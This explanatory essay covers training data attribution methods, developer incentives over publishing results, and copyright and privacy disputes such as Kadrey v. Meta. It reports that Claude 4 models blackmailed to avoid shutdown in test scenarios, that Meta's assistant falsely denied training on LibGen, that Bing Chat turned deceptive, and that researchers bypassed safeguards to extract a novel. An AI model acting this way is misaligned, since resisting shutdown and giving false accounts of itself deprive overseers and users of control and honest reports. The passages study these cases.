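# How developers' incentives shape which training data attribution results are published, and how much to trust them

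## What an attribution finding is and who can produce one

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a large language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. In later stages, together called post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior with smaller datasets, such as sample conversations. Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training text caused a model to do a particular thing. A novelist might want to know whether a model's prose depends on her books, and a safety researcher might want to know where a habit of deception came from.

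An attribution finding is a claim that particular training data caused, or did not cause, a model's ability, output or fault. Researchers usually define the question by how the model's behaviour would differ if the data had been left out. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) also considers the effect of adding examples. A passage can closely resemble a model's output and still make no difference, because the model would have learned the same thing from many other passages. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an analyst must choose which behaviour to explain and what unit of data to credit, from a single word up to a whole source.

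Anyone can download and search an open training corpus and the model trained on it. But most leading developers keep their training text private, so only they can inspect it. For most widely used models, the company best able to answer an attribution question therefore also has the most at stake in the answer.

### Three kinds of evidence

The direct method is ablation, which means training one model with a body of text and another without it, then comparing them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to score every pretraining document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch. They drew on a larger pool of documents so that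 both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each), where guessing scores 25%. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

An ablation can also add data instead of removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with and without ordinary writing about AI, and others trained with synthetic documents about AI mixed in. Ablations are expensive because each answer takes at least one more training run. Someone also has to suspect a particular body of text in advance, because an ablation cannot search a corpus for the text responsible.

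Influence functions can do that search, at the price of being estimates. They approximate what retraining without one example would do. In the form that Deng and colleagues derive:

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

- θ stands for the trained model's parameters, and θ′ for the parameters it would have had without the training example z.
- f is the behaviour under study, usually the loss on some chosen output, a number that is high when the model finds that output improbable.
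- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z: how much that loss would change with a small nudge to each parameter. ∇f(θ) is the same thing for the behaviour under study, and the raised T means that one multiplies matching entries and adds them up.
- H, the Hessian, records how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into a distance. Where the loss is nearly flat, a weak pull moves the parameters a long way.

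A positive result means the loss would rise without z, so z helped produce the output. Some papers reverse the sign because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight instead of removing it.

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, and always output its value. Its two training examples are the numbers 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from θ. Training sets θ to their average, 4, and H equals 1. The question is what made the model as good as it is at producing 6. The loss on that query is ½(4 − 6)² = 2, and its gradient is 4 − 6 = −2. The training example 6 has the same gradient, so the formula gives ½ × (−2) × 1 × (−2) = +2. The training example 2 has a gradient of +2, so the formula gives −2. By this estimate, training on 6 helped the model produce 6, and training on 2 made it worse at doing so.

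Retraining such a model is an easy way to check the estimate. Without the 6, θ becomes 2 and the loss rises by 6 to 8, where the formula predicted a rise of 2. Without the 2, θ becomes 6 and the loss falls by 2 to zero, as predicted. The formula gets the sign right both times but understates the rise by a factor of three. It extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing either example here removes half the data.

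In a real corpus each document is a tiny share of the whole, so that error shrinks, but there are others. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely reach, and that H is far too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it. They also tested the scores against retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given grammatical pattern or fact, kept the cases that only the full model had learned, and looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each. For one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of those sentences contained the pattern, while for facts the figure never passed 35%. Many of the remaining sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and may well have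 had some influence. The models had an old, small design and were each trained once, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial system.

A high influence score is a prediction that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour, and it remains untested until someone removes the example and retrains. Rosser and Lee tested such predictions in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using post-training data for OLMo 3, a model with an open corpus. They scored 25,000 examples for their contribution to seven behaviours, removed the top 10% and then the top 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, whether the scores came from influence functions or from methods that need less compute. Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Rosser and Lee used a reduced version of the training, and they suspect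 that the model had most of these behaviours before the stage they studied. If so, few of the examples were responsible for those behaviours, but each method still produced a ranked list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that different kinds of method also rank the same documents differently. Whoever publishes a finding can therefore affect it by choosing the method.

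Researchers sometimes train a finished model further on new text, see a fault recede, and infer where the fault came from, without removing or scoring any of the original training data. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by adding invented stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. They concluded that the model had been falling back on expectations from pretraining, "most likely" picked up from science fiction. But they removed no science fiction from the corpus, and showing that new text can change the behaviour doesn't establish which old text produced it. They also got large improvements from conversations, with no fiction in them, in which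 the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. They have better evidence for pretraining in general than for science fiction, including a test in which the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### Who can run the analysis

Ablation and influence functions both require the training corpus. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish "model developers" from "external attributors" and test how well outsiders can attribute a model's behavior when they cannot access its internals and must train a stand-in. The stand-in gave useful scores only when it came from the same architecture family as the original model. The outsiders had the training data in every case, because the task as the paper defines it cannot be done without it. Without the data, they could only attempt membership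 inference, which means guessing whether a given text was in the corpus and does not show how that text affected the model.

Indirect inference requires only a model that can be trained further. Outsiders can train any model whose parameters are public, and some commercial models through developers' paid fine-tuning services. So when a model's corpus is private, outsiders can produce and check only the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, and must rely on the developer for the two stronger kinds.

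### Where a result can be lost

Sometimes nobody runs the analysis. Expense is an innocent reason, and an important one for ablations. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, said of data-filtering experiments that the big developers "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it", in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A company may also prefer not to know the result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts an allegation by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers against gathering data on children who used Meta's virtual-reality devices. Although that allegation doesn't concern training text, a lawyer defending a copyright suit has a similar reason to hope that nobody calculates how much one book contributed to a model.

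A developer can also run the analysis without publishing the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Outsiders cannot tell a withheld result from an analysis that was never run. After Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) records that Microsoft never published a report on the episode. Outsiders do not know whether the company's engineers traced the behaviour to training data.

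Partial publication is harder to judge, because the published part may be sound. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper by Facebook employees on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. They know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, although the company has presumably tried some. An attribution team can likewise try several filters, thresholds and behaviours and write up only the best result. Chen and colleagues deserve some credit for reporting that one of their three filters slightly raised the score on hazardous knowledge, even though that filter included the classifier that had done best in preliminary tests.

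The summary of Chen and colleagues' paper also reports a 33% relative reduction, and someone who reads only the summary will picture a much larger effect than the paper found. The figure is correct, since the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model 5.8, but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The paper gives both versions further down, so a careful reader can catch this problem with simple arithmetic. But the paper doesn't show which analyses a company kept to itself or never ran, and readers have to guess how many there are from the developer's motives.

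### What developers gain and lose

Cheng and colleagues made the fullest attempt to set those motives out, in research they did in June 2024 for the Future of Life Foundation. They give four reasons why developers keep training data private:

- A well-chosen corpus is a competitive advantage.
- Some of the material is proprietary or under licence, and the developer has no right to pass it on.
- Some of it is personal, such as logs of users' conversations.
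- Disclosure would invite more legal challenges over how the developer collected and used the data.

All four apply to attribution results as well, since a result of this kind points to particular training text.

A developer's engineers could use attribution privately to trace false statements to their source, choose better data, build smaller models and study why a model deceives. If the public had the same tool, authors could more easily find their work in the corpus and critics could more easily hold the company to account. Cheng and colleagues judge developers "reasonably strongly disincentivized" from offering it publicly and expect most to use it in-house. As a compromise, they suggest that developers show only results from sources they can share, such as Wikipedia. The tool would then give the public a selected set of results, leaving out those that involve licensed, disputed or personal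 text.

Cheng and colleagues argue this from cost estimates and conversations with researchers, and they did not count withheld results. Their forecasts provide a partial check on the argument.

They expected efficient and accurate attribution on the largest models within two to five years, between mid-2026 and mid-2029. Anthropic had already applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but the results of Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that accuracy remains the obstacle, at least in public work. Outsiders would not see a private success, so they can confirm this forecast only if a developer chooses to let them.

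The prediction that attribution would reach fine-tuned models first, because their training sets are much smaller, seems to match where researchers have been working. Rosser and Lee, Schoenegger and Roth, and *Concept Influence*, from the research group FAR.AI, all deal with fine-tuning data. It is less clear whether the results are reliable enough to act on, given what Rosser and Lee found when they retrained.

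Cheng and colleagues also thought it highly unlikely that governments would force developers to open their training data or offer attribution to the public. That forecast has held, though lawmakers have gone further towards disclosure than it might suggest. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no such summary from any leading developer, as they report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

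By August, more summaries of training data were available, although nobody can run an ablation or an influence function on a summary. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had 39 to assess and counted 20 more as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It had found some of the big developers' pages only by accident. One of the new summaries was Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to California's disclosure law with broad, general descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

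### Questions to ask of a finding

To assess an attribution finding, a reader first needs to know what the researchers measured, and then which model and corpus they used. Chen and colleagues measured a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which is different from measuring its ability to help build a weapon. The model was of "medium" size and was trained on data that only Anthropic can inspect. The effect could be bigger or smaller in Anthropic's largest models.

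Anthropic could have stopped publication, because the work depended on its private corpus and appeared on its own site. It also gains from the result. Its safety policy commits it to limiting the spread of dangerous information by its models, and this result offers a way to do so without making them much less useful. Had the filter failed, or ruined the model's grasp of chemistry, Anthropic would have had less reason to publish, and nobody outside the company would have known that a result was missing.

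## Copyright exposure: results offered in court and results forced out by it

Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can see attribution results that a developer decided not to publish. In US civil cases, each side can demand internal documents from the other, and some of those documents end up in public filings. Developers also present their own attribution results in court through hired expert witnesses. Both happened in Kadrey v. Meta, a case about the books Meta used to train its Llama models. Meta relied on expert evidence that a single book makes no measurable difference to a model, while internal company documents reportedly recorded clear gains from adding books in bulk.

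### Why an attribution result is legal evidence

US law generally prohibits copying a protected work without permission unless the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Market effect usually matters most, and the defendant has to prove that the copying was fair use overall.

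Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to Llama in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He described three ways training a model could damage an author's market. The model might reproduce the book, so that people read the output instead of buying a copy. Developers who train without paying might deprive the author of a licence fee. People might also use the model to write so many competing books that the author's sales fall, which Chhabria called market dilution.

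Reproduction, licence fees and dilution all involve claims about what training data did to a model. Reproduction depends on memorisation, a model's ability to repeat passages of its training text closely or word for word. A licence fee depends on how much the work improves the model. For dilution, Chhabria wrote that the proper comparison is with a world in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books. That calls for an ablation, which would compare how well models trained with and without those books write books that compete with the originals. Only Meta could have run one on Llama's own training data.

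A developer can have conflicting legal interests in how much its training data appears to matter. Meta defended copying whole books on the ground that models work better with more good text. Judge Chhabria accepted this, but noted in a footnote that it weakens Meta's position on market harm, because a model that has learned more from books can probably write better competitors. Meta also wanted to show that no market for licensing the books could form, an argument that depended on each book being nearly worthless.

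The authors suing Meta had the opposite difficulty. Their lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that books were valuable enough for Meta to pay for. But to show that Meta had not needed to copy the books, they also pointed to models it had built without the pirated collection and described the improvement from piracy as marginal. Both sides therefore needed books to matter in one part of their argument but not in another.

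Under German law, memorisation can infringe copyright even when nobody reads the output. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, and that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover them. On that reasoning, a developer that publishes proof that its model memorised a copyrighted text may also be showing that the model contains an infringing copy.

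US judges have not settled on one answer. Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court found in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use, and likened it to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because no schoolchild can help millions of people produce competing books. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That price reflects the damages Anthropic risked at trial and is little evidence of how much a book adds to Claude.

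Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but his ruling covered only the thirteen authors who had sued. He thought that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. The case was still going a year later. In June 2026, Meta's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026) argued against the plaintiffs' request for an early appeal. A developer deciding whether to publish a result about books therefore has to assume that a future opponent in court will read it.

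### The experiments inside Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and other authors sued Meta in 2023. Meta had taken their books from "shadow libraries", websites that give away books regardless of copyright. The most important one here is Library Genesis, or LibGen.

Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books were worth having. According to Chhabria's account, Meta planned to arrange licences if they were. It would thus use attribution to decide what to buy, by training on the books and measuring the gain. The head of Meta's generative AI work discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But publishers often did not hold the rights for AI training, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the matter had reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the LibGen copies instead.

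Business Insider reported the experiments in April 2025, in an article that also appeared as News Controller's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025). Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. In one experiment, using fiction and books on science and technology raised the score on the BoolQ test by 4.5%. Fiction alone raised it by 6%. Gains reached 5.5% on SIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations.

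The size of the gains depends on whether those figures are percentage points or relative improvements. Business Insider treated them as percentage points when it converted a 5% gain into almost 800 of BoolQ's 15,942 questions. If Meta's researchers meant relative improvements, a model that began at 75% would have gained 4.5 points from the fiction, rather than the 6 the article implies. Either gain would be useful, and the argument below works with both.

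The experiments have some limits as evidence about books. The researchers swapped books in for other text, so they measured how much better books were than the text they replaced. The fiction-only mixture scored 1.5 points higher on BoolQ than the mixture with science and technology. Fiction may be better preparation for that test, but the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs. Business Insider reported no repeat runs and no margin of error.

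The article's example also suggests too direct a link between a book and an answer. One BoolQ question asks whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the article suggests that only a model trained on Tolkien's books could know for sure. But BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, from which the model has to work out the answer. Better scores may mean that books improved the model's reading in general, rather than that any one novel supplied the answer.

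Meta had also obtained a less flattering result, which the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted from an internal message about tests on copyrighted works such as LibGen's fiction. According to the message, the "upside from using these is negligible" and the legal limitations are significant. The lawyers used it to argue that Meta had copied millions of books without training any Llama model on that first download. But a negligible upside helps Meta on the question of what books are worth.

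So even the documents that a lawsuit makes public have been selected. Lawyers choose exhibits that serve an argument, and journalists report the most striking numbers from them. A reader who saw only the "negligible" result, or only the 6%, would misunderstand what Meta's researchers had found.

### One book or all of them

In court, an expert witness for Meta reported that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, and called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, quoted the finding from Vanity Fair in April 2025. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites the company's expert Ungar for the claim that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution", and argues that books with so little individual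 value could never support a licensing market.

The expert's figure is compatible with the internal gains. Suppose that Meta's researchers added 100,000 books and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Dividing the gain equally gives:

6 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00006 points per book

The number of books is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. With it, the same experiment produces all of these results:

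| Books counted together | Share of a 6-point gain |
|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.00006 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | 6 points |

If the expert's 0.06% also means percentage points, an average book adds a thousandth of that amount. If every book added 0.06 points, 100,000 books would add 6,000 points to a test with a maximum score of 100. The 0.06% is therefore best read as a limit on what the experiment could detect, and it leaves the value of a book almost completely unknown.

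Noise makes it impossible to measure a single book's effect much better. On a test of 15,942 questions, 0.06 percentage points is fewer than ten questions. If a model answers three quarters of the questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 0.34 points (√(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 0.75 and n = 15,942). The random variation from which questions the test includes is therefore several times larger than the effect the expert was looking for. Two models trained on the same text in a different order will also score slightly differently.

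The researcher Lucas Beyer made a similar point on social media when the 0.06% figure began to circulate. According to Vincent's summary, Beyer warned that such a number means little without the model's size, the length of training, the details of the benchmark and the variation between experiments. The same caution applies to the 4.5% and 6% figures. They are far larger than the sampling error above, so they are more likely to be real, but one would want several training runs before paying for books based on them.

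Equal shares are also a simplification. Suppose two books explain the same custom, and a model gains one point on a test if it was trained on at least one of them. Removing both books lowers the score by a point, but removing only one doesn't change it, so an analyst who tests the books one at a time will report that each is worth nothing.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each book adds over every possible order of adding the books. Whichever book comes first adds a point and the other adds nothing, so each gets half a point. But computing this for a large corpus would take an impossible number of training runs, and an analyst still has to decide whether to credit books, authors or publishers.

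Vincent argues that no technical method can determine the right group, because it depends on who can bargain together. The 0.06% is relevant if every author negotiates alone, while a single coalition of everyone who ever wrote training text could claim credit for all of a model's performance. He considers both extremes unrealistic and would prefer values for individual firms, groups of firms and whole economic sectors.

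That seems right for a dispute about licensing, though Vincent also advocates compensating the people who create data, and larger groups produce larger numbers. The unit should match the decision, so Meta's expert has answered a novelist who asks whether the model would be noticeably worse without her book, but the expert's figure doesn't help a publisher negotiating over its whole list. Meta itself considered books in bulk when it was thinking of buying them, but considered them individually when it argued that it did not have to pay.

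### What the judge made of the books' value

Chhabria found that books make "especially valuable training data" because they are long, coherent and mostly well written, which helps a model work with large amounts of text at once. Meta's own staff supplied much of the evidence. One employee had written that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

Chhabria reasoned about the value of a single book much as Vincent had. He expected developers to license many books together even if no single book justified its own negotiation, and he found it hard to believe that such a market would not develop if companies had to pay. The authors' lawyers had made the same reply to Meta in a footnote, pointing to collective licences.

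None of this decided the case. Chhabria held that the authors could not count lost licence fees for training as market harm, however valuable their books were. Any copyright owner can say that a defendant should have paid for the disputed use, so counting the missing fee would make every fair-use case circular. He rejected the reproduction argument because Llama could output so little of the authors' text. He thought the remaining argument, dilution, could have won the case, but the authors had offered almost no evidence for it.

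The internal experiments probably wouldn't have filled the gap by themselves. BoolQ tests yes-or-no answers and SIQA tests social reasoning, while dilution is about whether training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing books that people will buy instead of the plaintiffs'. Chhabria noted other evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to produce long texts. But nobody showed how Llama would have compared with a version trained without copyrighted books, or how the difference would have affected sales.

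Meta's victory is therefore poor evidence that its expert's number is correct. Someone who knows only that Meta argued each book was worthless and won could easily conclude that the court agreed.

### Why Meta kept the results private

The Business Insider article quotes two people who think copyright explains why developers are silent about ablations. Vincent said that publishing the numbers would give content owners "firmer ground to stand on" and could undermine what the companies say in court. Bill Gross, whose company ProRata tries to get creators paid for their contributions to AI systems, was disappointed that developers gave the material no credit. Gross has a commercial interest in that view, and neither he nor Vincent was present when Meta decided what to publish.

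The internal messages in the authors' brief are better evidence. One document about LibGen contains the line "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen" and a warning that press coverage of a dataset the company knew to be pirated might weaken Meta's position with regulators. In another message, an employee worried that if Meta licensed even one book, it could not "lean into the fair use strategy".

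Meta named Books3, another collection containing pirated books, as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, but later stopped identifying its training datasets. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified that this was "a decision by our legal department" in which he had no input. When The Atlantic described the pirated origins of Books3, Meta employees discussed whether outsiders could deduce that Llama 2 had been trained on it too.

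The lawyers also describe how Meta trained its assistant to answer questions about its own data. One witness acknowledged that the assistant answered "no" when asked whether it had been trained on LibGen, and that this was false. A developer's legal position can therefore shape a model's answers about its training data, so those answers should not count as attribution findings.

The plaintiffs also made a weaker allegation about a script Meta ran to delete lines containing such things as copyright notices and ISBNs from the books. They said its purpose was to hide infringement, and Meta said it was removing repetitive text to improve the data. Judge Chhabria had already held the copying to be fair use, so he ruled for Meta on this claim in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. Developers commonly remove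 boilerplate when preparing training data, so the script alone is little evidence of motive.

All these quotations come from a brief by lawyers who were trying to make Meta look bad, and they lack much of their original context. They still show that legal and regulatory risk affected what Meta disclosed about its sources, but they do not directly show why it kept the ablation results private. One engineer mentioned more than 100 ablations during the development of Llama 4 and earlier models, and Meta would presumably not publish most of them. It may also want to keep its data recipe from competitors. But Meta could hardly have published the LibGen result while refusing to admit that it had used LibGen.

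### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation findings also depend on how they are measured, including which books one tests and how hard one tries to extract them. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text and never got more than 50 tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to repetition, but conceded that the model could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

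That concession deserves a lot of weight because it is a finding against interest, meaning a result that hurts the case of the side presenting it. The authors would have had a much stronger case if Llama had reproduced whole chapters. Since experts for both sides agree on roughly the same limit, readers have little reason to suspect that Meta's expert stopped looking too soon.

The limit applies to these books and models, after Meta had taken steps to stop the models repeating training text. One Meta employee complained that Llama was "annoyingly good at quoting books". Another worried that Meta might only be hiding memorised text by blocking its output, which did not seem "super ethical". Blocking the output may be enough to avoid market harm under US law, because readers cannot use text they never see. It might not be enough under the Munich court's reasoning, because the copy could still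 be in the model.

Outsiders can test memorisation without the training corpus if they already have the book. In 2025 Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did this with several models whose parameters are public. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce those tokens at least half the time for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel and for 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey.

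These academics had no obvious reason to help Meta, yet their result for Kadrey's novel agrees with what the company's expert told the court. Their result for Harry Potter would have been much more awkward for Meta. An honest test of thirteen authors' books can favour a developer even though the same model has memorised large parts of a more famous book, which probably appears many more times in the training data, whole or in quotations. A developer that wanted a reassuring average could get one by including enough obscure titles.

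The extra safeguards on commercial systems do not always work. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting long passages from products whose parameters are private. After they bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 produced only about 4% of the same book before refusing to continue. The output alone does not show whether OpenAI's model had memorised less or its safeguards were harder to defeat.

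OpenAI's filing of October 2026 gives a different kind of measurement, a count of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. This count is useful for judging how often people receive copied text in ordinary use. But most people never ask a chatbot to recite a book, so the model could have memorised a thousand novels and still produce a very low count. The total also depends on how long a match has to be and which works the search covers. The same rate can seem higher when it is stated as about 1,200 verbatim outputs per billion chats.

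Extraction studies exaggerate in the other direction if readers take them as a description of normal use, since few customers will bypass a product's safeguards and prompt it repeatedly to get a novel they could borrow from a library. Extraction shows what a determined person can get out of a model, and chat logs show what ordinary users did get. Neither measures how much a book contributed to the model's abilities, because a model may be able to reproduce a page that did nothing for its other abilities and may have learned a great deal from a book it cannot quote.

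### Signs that copyright shaped a finding

The clearest warning is a mismatch between the amount of data a finding covers and the amount the developer handles at once. Companies collect, buy and filter text millions of documents at a time. If a company reports the effect of one book, article or song, a reader should look for the effect of the whole collection. Without that figure, a small effect supports only the claim that removing one work would make little difference.

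A claim of "no effect" should also come with the smallest effect the test could have detected. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the source contributed nothing or the experiment was too noisy to measure its contribution. Developers know how to run more sensitive tests when money depends on the answer, as Meta did when deciding whether to license books.

Vague descriptions of sources are a weaker sign, because companies also use them to protect trade secrets. They are a stronger sign when the company used to be specific. Meta named Books3 as a source for the first Llama, but two years later its description of Llama 4 mentioned only "publicly available, licensed data" and information from its own products. It helps to check whether a lawsuit or newspaper investigation came between the two descriptions.

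Readers of a memorisation result need to know who chose the works, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the researchers were trying to extract text or only counting what users had received. Ordinary chats can produce a low number even when deliberate extraction produces a high one, and a developer facing a copyright claim has a strong incentive to publish the low one.

A company's spending plans can be better evidence of what data is worth than its witnesses' testimony. A discussion of spending $100 million on books suggests that someone at Meta expected them to improve the model, even though the company never spent the money. If a developer in the middle of a copyright case published an ablation showing that disputed books had made its model much better, the result would help its opponents, so copyright would give readers no reason to discount it.

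## Privacy liability: findings that would expose personal data

Publishing an attribution result about a private person can cause new harm, because it may reveal the information that the person wants to keep private. An author who sues over a book, by contrast, already has the text and learns from the result only what the model did with it.

Suppose a model correctly states the home address of a woman who isn't a public figure, and the developer uses influence functions to find out why. The top-scoring document is a forum post in which a neighbour mentions where she lives. Publishing that result with the post would spread the address further and give her evidence that the model learned from the post. Linking to the post instead of quoting it barely helps. Even confirming that her name was in the corpus could reveal something about her if the corpus included, for example, letters from a clinic.

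Attribution probably gives its clearest answers when a personal detail appears in only one place. If an address is on a single page, the model must have learned it there, so removing that page should make a visible difference. Removing one of the thousands of pages that give a film star's birthday would change little. Developers that publish only what they can safely show will therefore tend to publish the less clear results, about famous people and public sources.

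### What European law asks of a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is already public. Article 17 gives people a right to have such data erased in some cases, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research. Regulators can order erasure and, for serious breaches, impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

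A developer can delete the neighbour's post from its corpus, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. To remove the post's effect completely, the developer would have to retrain the model without it, and the same ablation would measure that effect. A result showing that the post made no difference would help the developer refuse to retrain, while one showing that it did would help the woman if the law treats the model itself as holding her data.

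In September 2024 the Irish regulator put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. They had no common position at the time. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, it wrote, even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. Regulators should decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant:

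- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident.

Both tests cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They apply to "any data subject", so a low average rate of disclosure isn't enough. If a model revealed the addresses of ten people out of ten million, those ten could still object that it was not anonymous, even though the rate was only one in a million. One confirmed example can therefore expose a developer to more liability than a high average rate.

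An influence score alone would not establish whether a model contains personal data, because a post can influence the model's grammar without leaving a recoverable address. A developer also could not rule this out by blocking the address in the model's answers, because the Board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well.

The Opinion gives developers a reason to run tests as well as a reason to hide the results. A developer that claims its model is anonymous should ideally have records of who tested the model, when and how, what they found, and how likely re-identification is. If it can't show that its anonymisation measures worked, the regulator may find that it has failed in its duty to show compliance. These records go to the regulator, however, and the public may never see them.

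### Regulators have mostly ruled on other grounds

The main European cases since the Opinion have not tested whether a particular model holds a particular person's data. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe: One Fine, Zero Survivors* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

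Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models was lawful and transparent. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns private messages. Several companies had planned to train on messages that their AI agents could read, and the regulator obtained commitments that they would not. It called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and it didn't need to show that a model had memorised anyone's messages to reach that conclusion.

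Canadian regulators, applying Canadian law, examined the facts in more depth. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Federal and provincial investigators interviewed employees and saw results from OpenAI's internal evaluations. They concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information and had not obtained valid consent. These findings, too, depend on what OpenAI collected and did not require tracing an output to a record.

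During the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged that its models would disclose personal information in certain circumstances. It had tried to keep "sensitive or private information" out of the answers, but its categories were narrower than the legal definition of personal information, which includes opinions and rumours about people. When someone asked what the training data contained about them, OpenAI gave access only to records it could link to that person alone. Otherwise it said only whether the name appeared. Finding a person's records in a huge, unstructured corpus is hard, which may partly explain why OpenAI disclosed so little.

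### How Google counts memorised personal data

Google has published memorisation results for its Gemma models, whose parameters are public but whose training corpus is private. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its researchers sampled passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the passage. They counted an identical output as exact memorisation and one within a 10% edit distance as approximate. The memorisation rate is the share of tested outputs that match.

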